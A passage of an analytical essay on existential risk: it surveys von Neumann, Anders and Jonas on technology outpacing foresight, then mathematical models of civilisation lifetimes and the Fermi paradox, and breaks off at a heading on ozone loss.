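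| Limit | Where it comes from | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 in a million | Compton, according to Buck | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | Price, from airline accidents | 800 |
| 1 in a billion a year | The asteroid test | 8 a year |
| 1 in 10^15 a year | Kent, from rules on nuclear waste | 0.000008 a year |

I doubt that one in 10 million is low enough. A plane crash kills a few hundred people, so by Price's own principle the limit for killing everyone should be far stricter than the limit for flying, which is presumably why he calls one in 10 million an upper bound. It also matters whether the limit applies to each experiment or to each year. If it applies to each experiment, a civilisation that ran one a year at that risk would reach even odds of destruction in about seven million years, and one that ran a thousand a year in about seven thousand.

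Very strict limits have their own problems. Kent accepts that research brings benefits, and that a small chance of saving many lives could outweigh a smaller chance of ending them all. Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could block anything by describing a big enough catastrophe, however implausible. Price replies that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny. This works when there are independent experts to ask, but Johnson points out that there were few for colliders, because almost everyone who understood the physics was connected with the machine.

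Even Price's generous limit can be hard to meet once we allow for argument error. A reported risk of one in a billion is well below the limit. The corrected figure of one in a million is ten times the limit, and if we give that correction only a 10 per cent chance of being right, the risk is almost exactly at the limit.

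## Von Neumann, Anders and Jonas on power that outruns prediction, 1955–1979

Limits of this kind apply to one experiment or one technology at a time. The Polish engineer Alfred Korzybski made a claim about technology as a whole in *Manhood of Humanity* (1921). He thought that natural science grows in geometric progression, with each generation multiplying what the last one knew, while law and other social knowledge grow in arithmetic progression, by a fixed step. If both start at 1, and science doubles each generation while law gains 1, then after ten generations science stands at 1,024 and law at 11. Korzybski argued that because the two depend on each other, strain builds up until violence forces a readjustment. He had no unit for measuring either, so the progressions are closer to a metaphor than a finding. Three writers of the nuclear age also thought that one human ability was running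 ahead of another, but each thought that something different was falling behind.

### A planet with no room to spare

John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) attributed the danger from technology to the limited size of the Earth. Von Neumann was a mathematician who had worked on the atomic and hydrogen bombs and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that the industrial revolution's cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication could have let people do their old tasks in less time. Instead, they mostly did larger tasks in the same time, because human reaction times and habits hardly change. Each advance therefore affected a larger area. Until the early twentieth century there was always more territory to expand into, which von Neumann called a safety factor. By 1955, he argued, the effects of technology were approaching the size of the planet, and expansion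 could no longer absorb them.

The shortage of room first became apparent in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a serious military defeat. Von Neumann expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

So far, von Neumann's argument has little to do with prediction. He wrote that the crisis "does not arise from accidental events or human errors", and he most feared war between states that knew what their weapons would do, which is a coordination failure. Foresight matters more in the second half of the essay, where he considers remedies.

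Von Neumann rejected bans on dangerous technologies for three reasons. First, useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". Officials had tried to keep military science apart from open science, but their secrets lasted perhaps five years, and a ban would have to last much longer. Second, every state would gain by breaking a ban, so it would need worldwide enforcement, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the world had already solved its political problems. Third, he thought industrial society would never accept such restraint unless the disasters it feared had already happened.

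The later record is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, much as von Neumann would have expected. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, without a world government or a nuclear war to frighten them into it. They gave up one way of using a technology, which seems to be easier than giving up the technology itself.

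Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that the antiwar mood of 1955 would last, since the revulsion after the First World War had failed within twenty years. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He offered no plan, because a detailed one would have to rest on guesses about how new technology would transform politics and society. He argued that nobody can work out those changes beforehand and that most first guesses about them turn out wrong. Instead, he said decision-makers would need patience, flexibility and intelligence. He did not define these qualities, but they fit his argument. People need intelligence to judge each case as it comes, flexibility to drop a first guess that has failed, and patience because no single decision will end the crisis.

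Von Neumann also thought the human species had a "congenital ability to come through" such tests. This is the weakest step in the essay, because the record of past survival is subject to the same observation selection effect as the safety arguments for colliders. People also passed the earlier tests while they still had room to expand, by his own account.

### How his forecasts turned out

*Americans to Celebrate* (Ellenberg, 2025) recounts that *Fortune* magazine had asked several public figures to imagine the next 25 years, so von Neumann wrote about the years up to 1980. He declined to say whether a war would come by then. Some of his other forecasts are definite enough to check, although he dated several of them only to "a few decades" ahead.

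| Forecast | When | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplies of coal and oil would grow | Within two decades | Correct. Oil production more than tripled by 1975 |
| Computers would run industrial processes and help with planning | No date | Correct well before 1980 |
| More countries would acquire weapons of great destructive power | No date | Correct. France and China tested nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974 |
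| Energy might be free, with coal and oil used mainly to make chemicals | A few decades | It did not happen. Reactors supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity in 1980 |
| Industry would turn from chemistry to transmuting elements | No date | It did not happen on any large scale |
| People would probably intervene in the climate on a scale hard to imagine | A few decades | Nobody has done so deliberately. The United States seeded rain clouds over Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War |

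Von Neumann forecast well when he extended something already under way, but he went wrong when he assumed that people would use a new capability as widely as physics allowed. Half a dozen forecasts by one man cannot show how predictable technology is in general. Still, he was unusually well placed to know, and his mistakes about energy were in the field where he had official responsibilities.

In his passage on climate, von Neumann noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He treated this as a sign that people could learn to control the climate, not as a danger. The dangers he described came from deliberate intervention, including "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined". He also believed that meteorologists would soon be able to predict the results of an intervention in detail. A few years later the meteorologist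 Edward Lorenz found that tiny differences in the starting conditions of a weather model grow until they ruin a detailed forecast, although scientists can still predict that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet.

### Knowing without imagining

A year after von Neumann's essay, the philosopher Günther Anders (1956) argued in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of the Human*) that people can make things whose effects they cannot picture, such as the hydrogen bomb. He called the widening distance between human beings and their products *das prometheische Gefälle*, the Promethean gap. It includes the gaps between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, and between knowledge and conscience. For example, people can kill hundreds of thousands from the air but cannot mourn them.

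Anders explained this by supposing that some human faculties can expand further than others. We can extend what we make and what we think more or less as far as we like, but we can extend our imagination much less, and our feelings hardly at all. A person can perhaps repent of one killing, but nobody can repent in proportion of a hundred thousand. Anders later corresponded for years with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had taken part in the Hiroshima mission. Anders asked, "How should one repent 200,000?" in a letter quoted in Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World*.

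More information does not close this gap. Anders granted that people in 1956 knew what a nuclear war would do, but he wrote that they *only* knew it, and that such knowledge is closer to ignorance than to understanding. Some people even say they already know, to avoid being made to think about it further. Expertise and rank do not help either. The president grasps the danger no better than a miner does, so the people who hold the power to end the world are incompetent to hold it. Anders cited press reports of a bomber pilot who had helped to destroy cities and tried, after the war, to take in what he had done. The pilot gave up and entered a monastery, and after a year there he told reporters, "I still don't get it."

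This is not a failure of foresight if the test is whether an accurate forecast would have told people anything new. It resembles the case of governments that had read the warnings about a pandemic and did not stock enough masks. The Promethean gap could still make a catastrophe more likely, and Anders described how in *Reflections on the H Bomb*. A person planning to kill someone can ordinarily picture the result, and this holds him back. When the result is too large to picture, he loses that restraint, so it is easier to drop a bomb on a city than to murder one person. Division of labour makes it easier still, because so many people each contribute a small step that nobody feels responsible for the whole, and all of them can do their jobs conscientiously.

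Anders also thought that so few people in the 1950s were afraid because generations of belief in progress had taught them that history keeps improving without end. In his view, even those who had stopped believing this still felt about the future as if they did.

Anders's evidence consists of examples and his own observation, and he openly defended exaggeration as a method, comparing it to a microscope that shows what the naked eye would miss. The Promethean gap is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about psychology. One objection to it is that people often act on dangers they cannot feel. An engineer can design a dam for a once-in-a-thousand-years flood without grieving for anyone in the valley. Anders also distrusted calculation, because a machine that weighs profits against losses treats the end of the world as a finite loss that some benefit might justify. Calculation can have that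 effect, but it can also make a risk easier to imagine, as Kent's arithmetic about colliders did by converting a tiny probability into 120 expected deaths.

Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects from a Marxist position that blaming a failing shared by all human beings leaves out class and capital. Anders thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class problem of the atom bomb from a working-class one. He was right that the bomb would kill people of both classes, but it does not follow that everyone has an equal part in deciding which weapons to build. The Promethean gap also cannot explain why some people profit from a dangerous technology while others only live near it.

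Anders recommended that people practise stretching their imagination and feelings until these match what they are able to do. He admitted that this might be impossible, in which case the situation was hopeless, and that he could not describe the exercises. A reviewer for Public Discourse finds this appeal to feeling too vague and thinks Anders needed a religious account of human nature. Whether or not he needed one, the complaint about vagueness is fair, because nobody could tell from what Anders wrote whether the exercises were working.

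### Jonas's argument

In the lecture *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) came closest to claiming that power outruns prediction. He contrasted modern technology with the conditions that earlier ethics had taken for granted. A farmer or a sailor could not do lasting harm to the earth or the sea. Actions mostly affected neighbours and contemporaries, and the results appeared soon. Anyone of good will therefore knew enough to act well, and nobody blamed them for distant, unintended consequences. Jonas wrote that because people's power did not reach far, they did not need "a long arm of predictive knowledge".

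The argument that this has changed runs as follows.

1. Actions taken for immediate purposes now have effects all over the planet and far into the future.
2. These effects add to one another and cannot be undone, so those who act later face a different world from the one in which the process began.
3. Each new situation is therefore unprecedented, and past experience gives no guidance.
4. To act responsibly, people must know about consequences as far as their actions reach.
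5. Knowledge of consequences falls behind the technical knowledge that gives people their power.

Good will alone is therefore no longer enough for people to act responsibly, and they may not be able to do so at all.

Jonas mostly asserted the last premise rather than arguing for it, but there is a good reason to believe it. An engineer only has to produce one effect reliably to make something work, but predicting the consequences requires considering every other effect too, including what happens when millions of people use the thing and change their behaviour because of it. For example, the designers of Castle Bravo knew how to make the bomb explode but didn't know enough to predict the size of the explosion.

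The third premise is too strong. A situation can be new as a whole while its parts are familiar. Von Neumann used the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa to estimate how much dust would cool the planet, and physicists used cosmic rays to judge whether colliders were safe. In both cases, something similar had already happened in nature. Experience is less useful where no such precedent exists, or where the outcome depends on how societies respond, but that is a narrower claim than Jonas's.

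Jonas drew two duties from the argument. Knowledge becomes "a prime duty", so those who hold the power must find out what it will do. Since they will never find out enough, they must also recognise their ignorance and treat it as a reason for restraint. Both duties fall under a general rule that people should act only in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The word "genuine" matters because Jonas feared both physical extinction and the remaking of human nature through drugs and genetic control. He addressed the rule to governments more than to individuals, but because "the non-existent has no lobby", he doubted that elected governments would follow it.

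Jonas spoke of "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee" and over our power to evaluate and judge. He thought modern science had destroyed the grounds for saying what people should aim at. On this view, people with a perfect forecast would still not know what to do with it.

### Giving the worse forecast more weight

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979, Jonas turned restraint into a rule for decisions. He argued that when the stakes are high enough and forecasts conflict, people should give more weight to the worse forecast. One reason was that evolution works in small steps and can tolerate many mistakes, while technology takes large steps. Developments also gather momentum, so people have more freedom at the beginning than later. But his main reason was that no one has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, even if he may gamble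 with his own life.

The rule works only if people take distant dangers seriously. In 1972 Jonas had said that fear works only for dangers close enough to strike us, and had wondered whether anything but a sense of the sacred could make us heed later ones. By 1979 he thought that people had a duty to picture the distant harm and bring themselves to feel an appropriate fear, which he called the "heuristics of fear". This is very close to Anders's view. *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?* (Grelz, 2025) shows that the similarity was no accident. The two had been friends since the 1920s. Before publishing a book of essays in 1974, Jonas wrote to Anders to apologise for coming so near to his arguments, and Anders replied that he was proud of Jonas, as a son is proud of his father.

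The obvious objection to the rule is that people can predict bad outcomes from inaction too. Suppose a government in the 1970s is deciding whether to build nuclear power stations. If it builds them, an accident might poison a region or the fuel might end up in weapons. If it doesn't, it will burn more coal, with the effects on the climate that von Neumann had mentioned. To follow the worse forecast, the government must first compare the two, and if both end in catastrophe, it can't use the rule to choose. It could choose the option with the lower probability of catastrophe, but that requires the kind of forecast that Jonas said people lack.

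Jonas's best reply is that the bad forecasts for action and inaction are usually unequal. Most bad forecasts for inaction describe forgone benefits, or harms that would leave survivors able to change their minds. People who hold back now can still build a technology next year, but they cannot reverse extinction. The rule also has no built-in preference for inaction. Jonas allowed that a statesman may stake everything to avert a supreme evil, though never merely to make life better. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth, inaction would have the worse forecast, so the rule would favour trying to deflect it.

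The reply works as long as waiting is safe. Let *q* be the chance that a new technology, released untested, destroys humanity. Suppose that *n* years of testing would reveal the flaw, and that the technology would remove some other danger with a yearly hazard rate of *h*. For small risks, waiting is safer when

$$q > n \times h$$

Suppose *q* is one in a thousand and *n* is ten years. If the technology protects only against natural extinction, *h* is below 1 in 870,000 and waiting adds a risk of less than 1 in 87,000, so Jonas is clearly right. If it would remove a man-made hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting adds a risk of about 1 per cent, ten times the risk of going ahead. The caution that Jonas recommends may therefore be the more dangerous choice for a civilisation that is already in danger.

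The rule also needs a standard for which forecasts count. Jonas thought the mere possibility of disaster was enough to make people consider it, which invites the objection about the dropped pencil. He can give the same answer, but only if he ignores disasters for which nobody can describe a plausible mechanism.

### What is missing, and what would supply it

| | What has grown | What falls behind | What would supply it |
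| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann | The area that technology affects | Room on the planet, and political organisation to match | New political forms, reached through many small decisions |
| Anders | What people can make and destroy | Imagination and feeling | Exercises to stretch the moral imagination |
| Jonas | The reach of action in space and time | Prediction, and the wisdom to judge what to aim at | Research into consequences, restraint, and a new ethics |

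Of the three, only Jonas made poor prediction central to the danger, and even he thought it was half of the problem. An accurate forecast of the next fifty years would have done most to reduce the danger he described. It would have helped von Neumann avoid some wrong first guesses, but the superpowers would still have shared a small planet. Anders would have expected people to read the forecast and carry on as before.

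The proposed remedies also conflict. Anders, and later Jonas, wanted to use fear, but von Neumann had seen the horror of the First World War fade before the Second. Jonas also wanted restraint, but von Neumann thought nobody would heed calls for it. He and Jonas disagreed most deeply about small steps. Von Neumann trusted a long series of them because people could correct each one as they went. Jonas distrusted them because the beginnings of a disaster "seem mostly innocent in their smallness", and by the time their combined effect is alarming, nobody can undo it. Neither offered evidence about whether people more often correct such steps in time or notice the danger too late, and whether a civilisation can survive by trial and error depends on the answer.

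## Models of how long technological civilisations last, since 1961

One unfinished history, our own, cannot settle whether civilisations usually correct their mistakes in time. In 1961 the American radio astronomer Frank Drake came to the subject from a different direction. He wanted to know how many civilisations in our Galaxy might be sending signals, since that would help to decide whether it was worth listening for them. His answer was a product of seven quantities, which Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, give in its usual form:

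$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

*N* is the number of detectable civilisations, and *R*∗ is the number of stars that form each year. *f*p is the fraction of stars with planets, and *n*e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. *f*l is the fraction of habitable planets where life arises, *f*i is the fraction of those where intelligence evolves, and *f*c is the fraction of those where intelligent life develops detectable technology. *L* is the average number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

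The first six terms together give the rate at which new civilisations appear. If one appears every ten years and each lasts a thousand years, there will be about a hundred at any time. *L* is not quite a measure of survival, because a civilisation can fall silent without dying out, as Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*.

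### The first guesses

According to Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the astronomers Sebastian von Hoerner, Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan soon concluded that *L* was the main obstacle to a precise answer because its value was uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Von Hoerner still guessed at a value in 1961. He thought that technology had been driven forward by a struggle for supremacy, which would lead to destruction if uncontrolled, and a desire for an easy life, which would similarly lead to decline. He gave a typical lifetime and a probability to each of four ways a civilisation could end.

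| Ending | Lifetime | Probability | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destruction of all life | 100 years | 5% | 5 years |
| Destruction of higher life only | 30 years | 60% | 18 years |
| Physical or mental degeneration | 30,000 years | 15% | 4,500 years |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 10,000 years | 20% | 2,000 years |

The average lifetime in von Hoerner's model is about 6,500 years. Nearly two thirds of his civilisations destroy themselves within a century, and they add only 23 years to that average. In Shklovskii and Sagan's book *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), an even smaller group of long-lived civilisations accounts for nearly all of the average. They thought that many civilisations might destroy themselves within a century of learning to communicate, but that a small fraction would survive for hundreds of millions of years. They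 settled on an average of about ten million years, which is what results if one civilisation in a hundred lasts a billion years.

*L* can therefore be large even if extinction is the usual outcome, because a few very old civilisations can outweigh many that die young. These first estimates also had little to do with foresight, because all three men were thinking mainly of self-destruction through war.

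### Many people with the means to end a civilisation

Sotos, a physician, replaced the guess with a model that has two parameters. *E* is the number of actors (individuals, groups or states) who control some means of ending civilisation. *P* is the chance that any one of them uses it, or sets it off by accident, in a given year. An actor refrains for one year with probability 1 − *P*. If the actors are independent and civilisation ends the first time anyone acts, the chance that it survives for *y* years is

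$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

Setting this to one half gives the median survival time:

$$y_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{E \ln(1-P)} \approx \frac{0.7}{EP}$$

The approximation holds because ln(1 − *P*) is very close to −*P* when *P* is small. The hazard rate is then *E* × *P*, and the mean lifetime is about 1/(*EP*).

Suppose that a million people could each end civilisation, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year. *EP* is 0.1, so the chance of catastrophe in the first year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent. The median survival time is 6.9 years. Survival is this short because so many people could end civilisation, even though almost all of them are harmless. Over a fifty-year career, each has only a one-in-200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

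Sotos expects biotechnology to produce numbers like these on any inhabited planet. Evolution requires a way of passing on information, and no such process is perfect, so any intelligent species will have hereditary diseases and want to cure them. But the knowledge needed to repair a genetic process can also be used to damage it, and a living weapon spreads by itself. To estimate how many people might one day be able to end civilisation, Sotos counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. There were about 1.5 million, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. None of these people could end civilisation with what they knew. Sotos put the current value of *E* at about two, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, and used the count only to show how large *E* might become after a few more discoveries.

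The formula is right given its assumptions, but its result depends heavily on the assumption that any attack succeeds completely. Sotos generalised earlier work by Cooper (2013), who modelled ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. There would be a thousand attacks in the first year, yet the population took an average of 8,000 years to fall below 4,000, because a smaller population contains fewer attackers. At 300,000 people there would be about one attack every 33 years, and at Cooper's growth rate of 2 per cent a year the survivors would double in 35 years. Sotos's model ends when a civilisation stops communicating, which could happen long before its last member dies.

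The other assumption is that *E* and *P* are constant and the same everywhere. Sotos says that letting *P* vary around its average would only shorten survival. This is true if *P* varies between actors within a civilisation, since one actor who is certain to attack is enough to end it, but not if *P* varies between civilisations. If half of all civilisations had a *P* of zero and the other half had twice the value in the example, the average *P* would be unchanged, but the first half would last for ever.

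This undermines Sotos's explanation for why we see no other civilisations. With *E* at a million and *P* at one in a billion, only one civilisation in 10^24 would still be communicating after 56,000 years, which Sotos considers few enough given the 10^24 or so stars in the visible universe. But if one civilisation in a thousand reduced its hazard rate to one in a million a year, nearly all of those would still be communicating then.

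*P* covers hatred and folly as well as incompetence and unsafe design, so how much better foresight would help such a civilisation depends on how much each contributes. If accidents made up a tenth of the hazard in the example, preventing all of them would raise the median from 6.9 years to 7.7. If they made up nine tenths, it would rise to 69. Foresight could do more at an earlier stage, by showing which discoveries would raise *E* while there was still time to prepare vaccines and detectors. Sotos recommends developing such defences alongside new treatments. Even then, every hospital would have good reason to adopt a treatment that made the world slightly more dangerous. The model therefore mostly describes malice and failed coordination, though it also includes accidents.

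### A civilisation that heats its own planet

The astrophysicist Adam Frank and colleagues have studied a danger that requires no hostility. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (2017) argues that any civilisation that uses a lot of energy must alter its planet, because the laws of thermodynamics are the same everywhere. Wright and colleagues give an example that involves no pollution. Human energy use has doubled in about thirty years. If it kept doubling at that rate for another 400 years, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and if the energy came from sources other than the Sun, the waste heat would warm the planet by about 50 degrees.

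Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, modelled a civilisation that gets its energy by burning things. Let *n* be its population, *G* the carbon dioxide in its atmosphere and *T* the planet's average temperature, with a subscript 0 for the values at the start. The population changes according to

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \min\left[n r_0\left(1+\frac{G-G_0}{\Delta G}\right),\; r_0(n_{max}-n)\right] - n r_0\left(\frac{T-T_0}{\Delta T}\right)^2$$

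and carbon dioxide according to

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = c\,n$$

Here *r*₀ is the growth rate before industry, *n*max the largest population the planet can feed, and *c* the emissions per person. The first expression in the square brackets represents the benefit of technology. The more a civilisation has burned, the faster its population grows, and growth doubles once carbon dioxide has risen by Δ*G*. The second expression slows growth as food runs short, and "min" takes the smaller of the two. The last term is the harm from warming, which depends on the civilisation's tolerance, Δ*T*. A climate model calculates *T* from *G*.

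Savitch and colleagues began their simulation of the Earth at the year 1820, with 1.29 billion people and 284 parts per million of carbon dioxide. They set Δ*G* at 30 parts per million and Δ*T* at 5 degrees. The model closely matches the real rise in population and temperature, but this is a weak test because they adjusted the death rate and the emissions per person to produce the match.

The damage is easiest to see once food limits growth. If the temperature then stopped rising, births and deaths would balance at

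$$n = \frac{n_{max}}{1 + \left(\frac{T-T_0}{\Delta T}\right)^2}$$

At 5 degrees of warming, the population would settle at half of what the planet could otherwise feed, and at 10 degrees, a fifth. Whether a civilisation gets near the maximum population depends mostly on how quickly the planet would warm at that maximum compared with how quickly the population grows. When Savitch and colleagues varied the simulated Earth's distance from the Sun and its initial carbon dioxide level, warming cut growth short in a significant share of cases. An earlier model by Frank and colleagues had produced three kinds of history: a smooth approach to a sustainable population, a boom followed by a partial die-off, and a rapid collapse towards zero.

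The decline in the 2021 model follows partly from its assumptions. Nothing in the model removes carbon dioxide, and the civilisation never reacts to the warming, so the temperature can stop rising only when nobody is left. Savitch and colleagues state that they studied how often civilisations trigger such a change and left the response for later work. Their results therefore cannot show whether a warning would help. On Earth, a warning would have helped most before economies came to depend on coal and oil, because warming is now largely a coordination problem.

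A collapse also does not have to be final. Blanco and colleagues simulated ten futures for humanity over a thousand years. In each, a civilisation uses up a stock of resources and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for some decades before starting again with part of the original stock. In seven of the ten futures, civilisation collapses in every run but is still active 38 to 91 per cent of the time.

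The lowest figure comes from a society with 600 units of resources that uses 2.5 a year. It lasts 240 years, lies dormant for 100, recovers a tenth of its original stock and lasts another 24 years before the next collapse. Repeating the cycle for the rest of the millennium gives about 384 active years, almost exactly what the simulations found. The result follows from the inputs, which Blanco and colleagues chose to suit each story rather than deriving them from observations. Every collapse in their equations leads to a recovery, so the model cannot show how often a collapse would be permanent. It does show that astronomers could find a planet silent while its inhabitants were rebuilding.

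### Whether conscious foresight lasts

In the models described so far, a civilisation dies while its members can still think about the danger. In the paper *Permanence*, the Serbian astronomer Ćirković examines the possibility that they lose that ability first. The idea comes from Karl Schroeder's 2002 science-fiction novel of the same name, and it is based on adaptationism, the view that natural selection explains most of the traits of living things.

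1. Conscious intelligence evolved because it helped animals to deal with situations they had not met before.
2. Once a species has fully mastered a task, it no longer needs to think about it. People throw a ball without working out its path.
3. Selection preserves a trait only while it is useful, and environments change.
4. A species that lives by technology depends on a complicated society, which will break down sooner or later. Animals that are suited to their surroundings without technology need no such support.
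5. Over millions of years, descendants who do not need tools or conscious thought will therefore replace those who do.

Schroeder's characters compare people who have settled in a swamp with the crocodiles that used to live there. The people can drain the swamp or build machines to live under water, but over thousands of years there will be wars and system failures, while the crocodiles only have to swim and eat. The same would happen on every world the species had settled.

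Ćirković takes the argument seriously but does not accept it. A civilisation that knew about the danger could surround itself with "concentric rings" of safety mechanisms, each starting to work when the ones before it had failed. Every ring will fail eventually, but the whole system need not, as long as people keep adding to it. The rings' protection multiplies, like that of the three barriers between a danger and extinction, provided that the rings are independent and someone repairs them. In a later review, *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) adds that the argument assumes evolution will always work as it has so far, though a species that can edit its own genes is an obvious exception.

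The second step also looks weak. Mastering one task has usually given people new ones to think about, and a technological society changes its surroundings so quickly that people keep facing unfamiliar situations. If consciousness is useful for dealing with the unfamiliar, such a society should still need it.

A forecast alone would not prevent this ending. In the novel, one ancient species studied its predecessors, understood what was coming and tried to escape it, but its descendants replaced it anyway. The difficulty was maintaining a precaution for millions of years, through generations that might not see the point of it. No enemy or reckless competitor was to blame. The species left living descendants, but its replacement would still be an existential catastrophe.

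### What the silence can show

In 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The argument now named after him, the Fermi paradox, compares the ages of planets with the time needed to settle the Galaxy. According to Ćirković's review, the typical Earth-like planet in our Galaxy is nearly two billion years older than the Earth, and settling the whole Galaxy would take between one million and 100 million years. If civilisations were common, some should have arrived long ago. We see no sign of any, so something must stop them from arising, lasting or spreading. The economist Robin Hanson called this obstacle the "Great Filter". If civilisations usually destroy themselves soon after they develop powerful technology, that would explain why we see none, and we should expect to destroy ourselves too.

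Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, turn this into a number. They assume a million Earth-like planets, each able to support life for about five billion years. If a fraction *f* of them produce a technological civilisation once, the expected number of civilisations at any moment is

$$N = 10^6 \times f \times \frac{L}{5 \times 10^9}$$

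If *f* is 1 and we are alone, so that *N* is no more than 1, *L* can be at most 5,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper limit, not a prediction. The limit depends entirely on *f*, and rises to five million years if one planet in a thousand produces a civilisation. They also calculate that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and about 100,000 years could exist at the same time and still fail to find one another.

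The failure to detect other civilisations makes it less likely that the Galaxy is full of long-lived, conspicuous ones. We would expect the same result if civilisations died young or had never existed, so anyone who wants to use it as evidence of self-destruction needs a separate reason to think that civilisations often arise.

If technological civilisations often arise, self-destruction has to be extraordinarily reliable to stop them all from spreading. Suppose a thousand civilisations have appeared in the Galaxy and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying itself before it could spread. The chance that all of them did so is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for applying something that might be true of one alien culture to every culture in the history of the Galaxy. Ćirković similarly objects to nuclear war as an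 explanation because politics on different planets is unlikely to be correlated.

Sotos and Frank both partly explain why every civilisation might fail, because biology or physics could confront them all with the same danger. But some civilisations might survive that danger. If 99 per cent fail, hearing from none would be unsurprising if there had been ten civilisations, but very surprising if there had been thousands, because some would probably have survived.

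Civilisations may instead be rare. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, considers rarity and deliberate concealment the only plausible explanations. If the first six terms of the Drake equation are set to 1, one civilisation would appear every year, and about ten billion would have appeared since the Galaxy formed. Crawford finds it hard to believe that so many left the Earth alone, or that they all agreed to hide. He concludes that these optimistic values are wrong, probably because life, complex life, intelligence or technology is very unlikely to arise.

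These biological terms are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, and that uncertainty alone can remove the paradox. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that life starts on every habitable planet, which would produce a million civilisations, and a 50 per cent chance that it starts on only one in a trillion. The expected number of civilisations is then about 500,000, yet there is a 50 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

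Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, explored the uncertainty by simulation. Planets in their model move between four stages, from no life to a "Space Age", with some chance of falling back at each. They drew 100,000 random combinations of durations and extinction rates, and calculated the chance that a signal from within 500 light-years would have reached us in the 65 years we have been able to detect one. The median chance was below 7 per cent if a tenth of stars had a habitable planet, and below 42 per cent if 60 per cent did. Where evolution took about as long as on Earth, the median fell to about 3 per cent. The cases in which silence was the expected result were spread continuously across the possibilities, rather than forming separate groups such as "life is slow" or "civilisations die young".

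This weakens the case that civilisations destroy themselves, but it is weaker evidence about long-lived civilisations than it seems. Spahn and Teufl let the average Space Age last between 10 and 10,000 years, which excludes million-year civilisations. They also considered only signals, but we could detect a civilisation that had spread through the Galaxy even if it sent us none. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests that no civilisation may have spread that far, because technology has modest limits everywhere and distant exploration is not worth the effort. In that case, the silence would not require life to be rare or a catastrophe to end civilisations.

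In *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that the probability of self-destruction had more effect on the number and age of civilisations in their model Galaxy than how readily life began or how fast it evolved. That probability would therefore be the most useful of the three to know, but the simulation had to assume a value for it and so cannot show how likely self-destruction is.

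Remains of dead civilisations would be better evidence. In *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015) calculated what a telescope might see. The flash from a nuclear war with the Earth's arsenals would be far too faint to detect from another star. Fallout could make the upper atmosphere glow green for several years, and dust could darken it for about ten. An engineered disease that killed every animal would release gases from decay for about 30 years. These periods are very short in the life of a planet, so finding no such remains so far is only weak evidence that there are none. Even a clear detection might not show whether a lack of foresight was to blame, because a laboratory accident, which would be a failure of foresight, could look just like a deliberate attack, which would not.

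### More than one world

Most of the causes considered here act on a single planet. A disease or a ruined climate on one planet need not harm another, so Sotos treats each planet as a separate civilisation with its own *E* and *P*. The limited reach of these causes is a serious objection to any claim that technological species go extinct by default.

Separation protects a species much more when living worlds can found new ones. With the 10 per cent hazard from the earlier example, one world lasts ten years on average. If ten worlds faced the same hazard independently and nobody resettled the dead ones, the last would survive 29 years on average. If each living world instead founds new ones at twice the rate at which worlds die, a species that starts with one world has a 50 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely, and one that starts with ten has a 99.9 per cent chance.

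Sotos replies that biotechnology comes before interstellar travel, because editing genes is much easier and people want to cure their diseases more than they want to emigrate. A species would therefore face the danger while it still lived on one crowded planet. That seems likely, but Sotos then has to explain why no species gets through the dangerous period, which brings back the problem of civilisations with different hazard rates.

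Some dangers would also reach a species' new homes. Vacuum decay would destroy every world it reached, and hostile self-replicating machines could travel wherever the settlers had. Schroeder's argument also applies to a species living on many worlds. A colony that still needed medicines or spare parts from its home planet would not survive long without it.

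## Ozone loss and the case for trial and error, since 1974

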